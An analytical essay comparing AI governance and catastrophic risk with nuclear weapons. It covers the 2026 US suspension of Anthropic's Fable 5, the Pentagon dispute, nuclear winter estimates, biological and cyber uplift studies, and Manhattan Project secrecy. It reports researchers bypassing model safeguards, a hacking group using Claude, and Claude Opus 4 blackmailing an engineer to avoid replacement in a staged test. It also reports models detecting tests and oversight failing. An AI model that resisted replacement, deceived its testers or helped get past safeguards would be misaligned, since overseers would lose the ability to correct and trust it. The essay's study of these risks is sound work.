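Trump signed an order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

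Ten days later the government stopped a release anyway, using export controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

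The reason for the order is disputed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.

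Anthropic said that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the incident down. But if its tests were sound, the order stopped customers from using Fable while leaving this particular ability available in other models.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

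Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a broader bargain, saying that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes his statement and calls these terms a surrender. The government's role depends on what "releases" means. If Anthropic now needs the government's agreement before it releases a model, the government has a standing power to block releases, but if Anthropic only has to share the model early, the government is a tester that once used an emergency power.

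The published rules don't show how far the state has taken charge, because the main framework is secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House met its 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary testing framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. After the events of June, a lab may well treat a voluntary request as an order.

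Restricted release has meanwhile become routine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company began this practice itself, so it is only partly evidence of state control.

The June order weakens Gibbons's parallel between a lab chief and a president with launch authority. Members of Congress have only proposed limits on the president's power to launch first, but the government has now shown that it can overrule a lab chief, at least while the model runs on the company's own servers.

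### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The same government had much less success telling Anthropic what its models should do. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion.

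Hegseth then formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors not to do even unrelated business with the company. Anthropic stood to lose far more than one contract, since many large American companies do some work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, under different laws, with opposite results:

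- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the wider campaign. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a procurement law of 2018, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing security tasks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

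On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work unless that court reverses the ruling.

The dispute shows the limits of the government's power as a customer. Hegseth could reject the product but could not make Anthropic change its terms, and the company's revenue kept growing without his department's business. The administration has since tried to avoid depending on any supplier's consent. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the military relies on without the government's approval. They must also, as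 far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. These rules would give the government control over the copies it buys, but the lab would still decide what to train next.

### A task force and talk of shares

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

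Putting an intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of the task force suggests that the White House increasingly sees AI as a security matter. But the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Groves had a budget, land and first call on scarce materials for the Manhattan Project, whereas nothing announced so far gives Clayton authority over any training run.

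Public ownership has also become a respectable idea. In June Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

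On the left, Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies outright and calls what they own a weapon of mass destruction in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). The libertarian-leaning R Street Institute replies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control.

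A 5 per cent stake would give the public some of the profits and very little control over the company. The government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and did not get a seat on its board. The export order of 12 June gave the government far more power over Anthropic than a 5 per cent stake would, so only a controlling share should count as the top rung.

### China and its labs

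China's government began vetting AI products earlier than America's did, and it did so by law. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The rules mainly concern political content and apply to services inside China. They have not stopped Chinese labs from publishing the weights of their best models worldwide.

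China's AI labs are mostly private. A hedge fund's founder created DeepSeek, and venture capital and technology companies financed Moonshot. But a Chinese company has less room to refuse its government than Anthropic had. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and no Chinese lab could expect to beat the defence ministry in court. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States. In June 2026 the Pentagon accused Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, of supporting the Chinese military, according to *Fortune*.

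Beijing has also tried to steer the labs' work, with mixed results. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. China's government has therefore come closer to directing a frontier lab than America's has, but DeepSeek still seems to have made the final technical decision. No public evidence suggests that China has a single national project like the Manhattan Project, though a secret one is harder to rule out there than in the United States.

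### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction that the state will take over is in "The Project", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, or late 2026 at the earliest. He thought the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI hacked critical systems by itself or helped novices make biological weapons.

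Aschenbrenner thought the government might work with the labs through contracts or a joint venture, much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, rather than nationalise them, and that the labs might merge more or less voluntarily. He expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought that only a government could protect model weights from Chinese spies, and that nobody would let a company's chief executive command the most powerful weapon in the world.

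One reply is that such a project is not inevitable, because armies depend on many technologies that governments never took over. A bomber needs electricity, steel and computers, but the state buys these on the open market and keeps only the last stages of production secret. If a model is more like electricity than like a warhead, the military can add its own data and tools in secret while the model itself stays on sale. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception among military technologies and so a poor guide to whether the state will take over AI.

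Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Aschenbrenner was roughly right about what would alarm Washington, a model's hacking ability, and about when attitudes there would change. He also predicted a project in which the labs would merge and their researchers would move to a secure site. Neither has happened so far, but his forecast still has two years to run.

The electricity comparison fits the Pentagon's agreements with eight suppliers well, but it fits the order of 12 June badly. The government feared what ordinary customers could do with the product as sold, and was not protecting a secret military use. A general-purpose technology can therefore attract controls normally reserved for weapons, even without a government project to build it.

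The June order may make a project less likely, since a government that can halt a release in an afternoon has less reason to spend trillions on taking over the laboratory. This would not satisfy Aschenbrenner, though, because stopping sales does not stop spies from stealing the weights.

### How far up the ladder

There is evidence against a drift towards state control, but not all of it is equally strong. Under Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public, a company owned by its seven co-founders gets 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board. This protects the founders from shareholders, but it would have made no difference on 12 June, because the government can issue an export order without a shareholder vote.

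Trump's stated opposition to regulation makes a formal licensing law unlikely while he is president, but it is little evidence of what his officials will do in an emergency. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Yet his officials had already taken Fable off the market, ten days after he signed the order disclaiming compulsory licensing.

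Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and global commercial sales are stronger evidence that the state does not have full control. Fable went back on sale around the world the day after the controls ended, whereas the United States has never sold anyone an atomic bomb. A state in full control of a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let the manufacturer offer it to foreign subscribers.

On this evidence the American government reached the gatekeeper rung in June 2026, but its position there is insecure. It has publicly forced only one company to withdraw its models, for less than three weeks, and no statute defines when it may do so again. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed at the time that Washington was able and willing to stop a frontier model from spreading, but had no clear answer about who should decide or on what evidence. Amodei had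 called that month for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous releases, so at least one leading lab wants the power put into law.

Klyman and Piliero's contrast therefore still holds for what labs build and who pays for it, but no longer for what American labs may release. It also depends on which year of nuclear development is compared with AI today. In 1940, according to Aschenbrenner, Enrico Fermi waited months for government funding for his uranium research and got only about $6,000. American officials are already far more involved in AI than they were in uranium then, but barely involved compared with 1943, when the Army was building whole towns for the atomic bomb project.

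The state would be firmly on the gatekeeper rung if Congress passed a licensing law, or if the government held back a model made by OpenAI or Google as well. To reach the next rung, director, it would have to control training as well as release. The clearest sign of that would be a lab having to ask permission before starting a large training run. Another would be the government using its emergency powers over industry to move chips from one lab to another, which Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project would require. Security clearances for all of a lab's senior researchers would be a more ambiguous sign, because the voluntary partnerships of the June memorandum could also lead to them.

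## Comparing how much harm each could do

The US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because officials judged that it could do serious harm. Officials have far less evidence for judging the harm AI could do than for judging the harm nuclear weapons could do. Afina and Lewis contrast a quantifiable nuclear danger with a largely hypothetical AI one. That contrast holds for the blast of a single bomb, but researchers predict most of the deaths from a nuclear war using models of something that has never happened.

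### From one bomb to thousands

Even the death toll at Hiroshima and Nagasaki is uncertain by a factor of about two. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that most writers use one of two sets of figures. American officials in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 dead at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki. In the 1970s, Japanese and international scientists added groups that the first count had missed, such as commuters and Korean forced labourers, and arrived at 140,000 and 70,000. Wellerstein sees no good reason to use a figure midway between the two estimates.

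On these figures, each bomb killed between 55,000 and 105,000 people on average. The American fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000, so the atomic bomb was no deadlier than a large conventional raid, but it needed one aircraft instead of about 280. At the end of 1946 the United States had around nine bombs. At the same average, that arsenal could have killed between half a million and a million people.

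Hydrogen bombs changed the scale. The first American test of one, in November 1952, released as much energy as 10.4 million tonnes of TNT, about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb's 15,000 tonnes. A test in 1954 reached 15 million tonnes, or 1,000 times as much. Destruction grows more slowly than energy, because a blast spreads in three dimensions while a city is more or less flat. The radius of a given level of blast damage rises with the cube root of the energy, and the area with the square of the radius:

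*1,000^⅓ = 10 times the radius, and 10² = 100 times the area*

Most of today's warheads are far less powerful than that, with yields equivalent to between 100,000 and several hundred thousand tonnes of TNT, because accurate missiles can destroy their targets with smaller explosions. The main danger now comes from the number of warheads.

### Famine after a nuclear war

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews research on nuclear winter, which depends on smoke reaching the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. To estimate the resulting famine, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot. They used the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight to simulate four staple crops and the ocean fish catch, then estimated how much food each country would have left in the second year after the war.

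The table shows four of their scenarios. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States and Russia in which China and several American allies are also hit.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
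| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that international food trade stops, people eat all stored food in the first year, and half the grain now grown for animals goes to people instead. It also assumes that each country keeps as many people as it can alive on a minimum ration and gives the rest nothing. The 5.3 billion are 80 per cent of the 2010 population, which the study used. Robock and colleagues now give about 6 billion, probably because the population has grown. The 2022 study estimated that 76 per cent of people would starve if people wasted no food, and 76 per cent of eight billion is 6.1 billion.

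In the smallest of these wars, 100 bombs would kill about 280 million people, or 4 per cent of the world's population. That is hard to reconcile with Afina and Lewis's statement that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation.

The assumptions about food could be too pessimistic. If countries shared all food equally, wasted none and ate all the animal feed, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* stresses that the long-term effects depend on how the food system adapts, including whether people can produce foods to make up for lost harvests. But the models leave out factors that would make matters worse, such as fallout and the loss of fertiliser and transport.

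The main scientific objection is that most of the smoke may not rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, a 2018 paper from Los Alamos, simulated the fires after a war with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million in the famine study, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the Los Alamos team started with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, their climate results were similar to those of earlier studies.

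The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the dispute to how each group models the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) used a more detailed smoke model and found that the climate effect depends heavily on how much fuel burns. When 10 kilograms burned per square metre, the soot washed out quickly and had no effect on the global climate. When 160 kilograms burned per square metre in 100 simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with eight to 15 in earlier work.

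The Los Alamos fire simulations also left out moisture. In later simulations that included it, smoke rose much higher, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses. This omission seems to seriously weaken the evidence against nuclear winter.

Other climate models support the claim that soot would cool the planet if it rose high enough. University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation in which a small regional war cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year and disrupted the climate for about six years. But agreement about the effects of soot in the stratosphere doesn't establish how much soot would reach it.

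The National Academies produced *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after the US Congress asked for an independent review. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It concluded that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires and how societies would respond, and that the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next.

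The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, because the committee assumed that countries would use only half their stockpiles. The famine study used 4,400, more than the roughly 3,900 that all nuclear states now have deployed. If soot decreased in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would still produce about 68 million tonnes, well above the amount in the scenario where 2.5 billion people starve. The real amount could be much lower if many of the warheads hit missile silos instead of cities.

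Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in keeping nuclear threats credible affects their judgement. That may be so, but the missing moisture is a better reason to doubt the Los Alamos result than who funded it. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

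### How AI might cause mass deaths

The best evidence on how much harm AI could do concerns biological weapons. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain or make a pathogen, grow it and spread it, and most people lack the laboratory experience. A model that explains methods and diagnoses failed experiments might make up for some of that inexperience. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed around 50 million people, more than 50 times as many as the American arsenal of 1946 could have killed.

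Labs publish some of their own test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic described a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give novices serious help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies took similar precautions in 2025.

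Producing a working virus takes much more than a good plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a controlled trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, which mainly measured how many completed the core steps of producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

This trial is the best evidence against the fear that AI can turn amateurs into bioweapon makers, but it is weaker than it looks. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80 per cent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 63 per cent of the others. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the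 leading models have improved a great deal since. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) instead tests how much AI helps people with written questions, coding and other computer-based work. It had ten participants without a scientific background and 47 with one, most of whom did a single task. Even a large effect in such a study would not show that AI can replace hands-on laboratory practice.

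The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, tried to put a number on the risk in 2025. It asked 46 specialists how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and their median answer was 0.3 per cent a year. They raised this to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, the chance would rise from 3 per cent to 14 per cent:

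*1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, and 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14*

Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had apparently done so by April 2025. Their forecast assumes that a model with a high test score gives real help in the laboratory, but the trial with 153 novices found little such help.

A second route is attacks on infrastructure, because AI can find software flaws and help exploit them in systems that run power grids, water supplies or hospitals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude presented as valid did not work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents have reached the top 5 per cent in cybersecurity competitions. Claude Mythos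 Preview later went well beyond such exercises.

It is much less clear how such attacks would kill people on a nuclear scale. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. A long nationwide blackout in winter could kill many thousands. Afina and Lewis accept that relying too heavily on AI in critical infrastructure could be dangerous but deny that it would threaten humanity's survival, and the evidence so far supports them.

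A third possibility is that developers lose control of a system that pursues goals they did not intend. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to resist correction, hide what it was doing and keep running after people tried to stop it. There is some evidence of the first two. In one of Anthropic's staged tests, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when it was told its successor would share its values. The designers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

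The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". That seems fair for deception and cheating, but cheating in a test does not show that a model could survive for long against people determined to switch it off.

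AI could also help a small group seize or keep power, through a mechanism that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems that obeyed one leader could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the possibility of refusal would be a weaker check on that leader.

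No controlled trial can test whether AI makes dictatorship more likely, and the evidence is mainly history and reasoning about incentives. The harm could still be large. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions, though it is impossible to say how much more likely AI makes a dictatorship like his.

### What surveys and forecasts add

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers on these risks. It had 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those invited, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

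Another group of respondents answered a version specifically about humans failing to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the numbers depend too much on wording to serve as measurements. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive.

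The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison, because forecasters answered the same questions about AI and nuclear weapons. The 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people. The table gives median probabilities by 2100, and its expert figures come from specialists in each danger.

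| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters and experts disagree about whether AI or nuclear weapons are more likely to cause a catastrophe, but both groups put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. However, the forecasts predate ChatGPT, and nobody can yet check predictions for 2100. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Faster progress does not necessarily mean more danger, but it is a reason to distrust the lowest estimates of AI risk.

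Physicists can calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but the likelihood of nuclear war is also a matter of judgement. In another of the institute's studies, from 2024, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045, while superforecasters gave 1 per cent.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Scientists on the Manhattan Project could largely settle one catastrophic risk with physics. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each reaction released enough heat to cause others, the reactions could spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen.

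Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report of 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air loses it:

*energy from fusion per second > energy radiated away per second*

They chose a reaction rate that favoured ignition and compared energy gains with losses over a range of temperatures. The losses were always greater. They also found that heating enough air would take a bomb far larger than any then planned. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

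According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, who led the project's research in Chicago, said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and Bethe denied that the physicists had ever calculated one. The figure is better evidence of the risk Compton would have tolerated than of the actual risk.

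Physicists could also be badly wrong about bombs. The designers of the 1954 test expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million, because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The ignition calculation was safer because the physicists had deliberately chosen assumptions that made ignition seem more likely.

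AI has no equivalent calculation. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that a credible probability needs either a record of similar events or a theory from which to derive it, and that estimates of extinction from AI have neither. Physicists had such a theory for the ignition problem. They could define the reaction, measure or bound the quantities involved, and reach a result that would settle the question.

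The physicist Max Tegmark has nevertheless urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they lose control of a very powerful system. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Tegmark and colleagues tested weaker models as overseers of stronger ones in four games. They measured strength with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the points. When the overseer was 400 points weaker than the model it oversaw, oversight succeeded 52 per cent of the time in a debate game but only 9 per cent in a simulated strategy game.

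So the chance of failure would be either 48 or 91 per cent, depending on which game most resembles the real problem, and nobody knows which does. Failed oversight would also not always lead to catastrophe. The experiment is useful for comparing methods of supervision, but its result is nothing like the inequality for nitrogen. Companies could still copy one part of the 1946 method by choosing assumptions unfavourable to themselves when they test a model.

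### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the fullest sceptical argument. By "normal" it means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. It predicts that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations have to test it, change how they work and satisfy regulators. It also argues that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would first fail at less important jobs, so nobody would give it more power.

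They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models safer. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so filtering emails on the recipient's side is the better defence. They favour policies that make society more resilient over policies that keep AI in few hands, because they think the latter would concentrate power dangerously and create single points of failure.

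Both men contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so they know the evidence. Their argument is convincing for hospitals, banks and power companies. It is less convincing for attackers, who do not need a regulator's approval and can tolerate repeated failures. Better defences can counter many cyberattacks, but Pilz and colleagues expect them to help less against biological threats.

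Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about early failures also assumes that a system behaves in small tasks as it would in large ones. Models that can tell when they are being tested weaken that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that real use gives people many more chances to catch bad behaviour than any test does, which is true as long as people deploy systems gradually and watch them closely.

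The Stanford CISAC commentary likens AI to nuclear winter because of the disruption from disinformation, political polarisation and fake media. Those harms are real, but none of them resembles the loss of most of the world's harvest. In the largest nuclear war scenario from 2022, famine kills about 15 times as many people as the bombs do, which makes nuclear winter a more alarming comparison than nuclear attack. The commentary's examples support only the claim that harm from AI spreads in a similar way.

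Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, tries to combine the two views. He expects AI's typical effects to be manageable, like those of earlier technologies, but sees a small chance of irreversible disaster, as with nuclear weapons. This framing is sensible and explains why sceptics and worriers can both cite supporting evidence, but it does not help us estimate how small the chance of disaster is.

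### Worst case, likelihood and speed

The worst case for AI is at least as bad as the worst case for nuclear weapons if one accepts the arguments about loss of control. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly. An AI system more capable than humanity might cause it if the system were hostile, but nobody has shown that such a system is possible or that it would be hostile. If one counts only harms with a known physical mechanism, the worst case for AI is a severe pandemic, which could kill far more people than the bombs of 1946 but probably fewer than a full-scale nuclear war today.

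Forecasters disagree about whether AI or nuclear weapons are more likely to kill a tenth of humanity this century. Enough nuclear weapons already exist to kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, so one bad decision could cause that many deaths. For AI to kill that many people, someone would still have to build a more dangerous system or get a current one to do something that the laboratory trial did not find it could do.

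Nuclear weapons and AI differ most clearly in how fast they could do harm. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and leaders may have only minutes to decide how to respond. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread. The World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic ten weeks after the first reports from Wuhan, and the first vaccines arrived by the end of 2020. Governments that had prepared would have time to limit an epidemic started with AI's help. But a cyberattack could spread within hours, and nobody knows how fast a loss of control over AI would unfold.

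Afina and Lewis's claim that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI was reasonable in June 2023. Since then, researchers have found models that break into computer networks, deceive their testers and help people plan biological attacks. Each of these could be a step towards mass deaths, but no test or incident has yet shown the whole sequence.

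## Comparing what scientists warned of and what they held back

Afina and Lewis saw no hard evidence in 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe. Physicists had none when they first warned of atomic bombs, so the lack of it does not make the early warnings about AI wrong. But people can warn of a danger without giving anything up, as they must when they hold back a discovery, a product or their own labour. The sacrifices made by the builders of each technology, and what they achieved by them, are therefore a better test of the analogy than their warnings.

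### Cables to Paris

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. In such a reaction, each neutron that splits a nucleus releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent.

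Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real until someone disproved it. Many arguments about AI risk still depend on which of these two views of caution people accept.

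In March the Columbia physicists found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Within weeks, Szilard's circle had won over Niels Bohr, two leading British physicists, a competing group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*.

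Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to hold back its results. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history published in 1945, says this was apparently because of a single letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart found more reasons in the French team's papers and recollections. A press release had wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact which, so far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They might lose funding for research on nuclear power if others published first. And they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. In May 1939 they applied for patents on nuclear power and on a uranium explosive.

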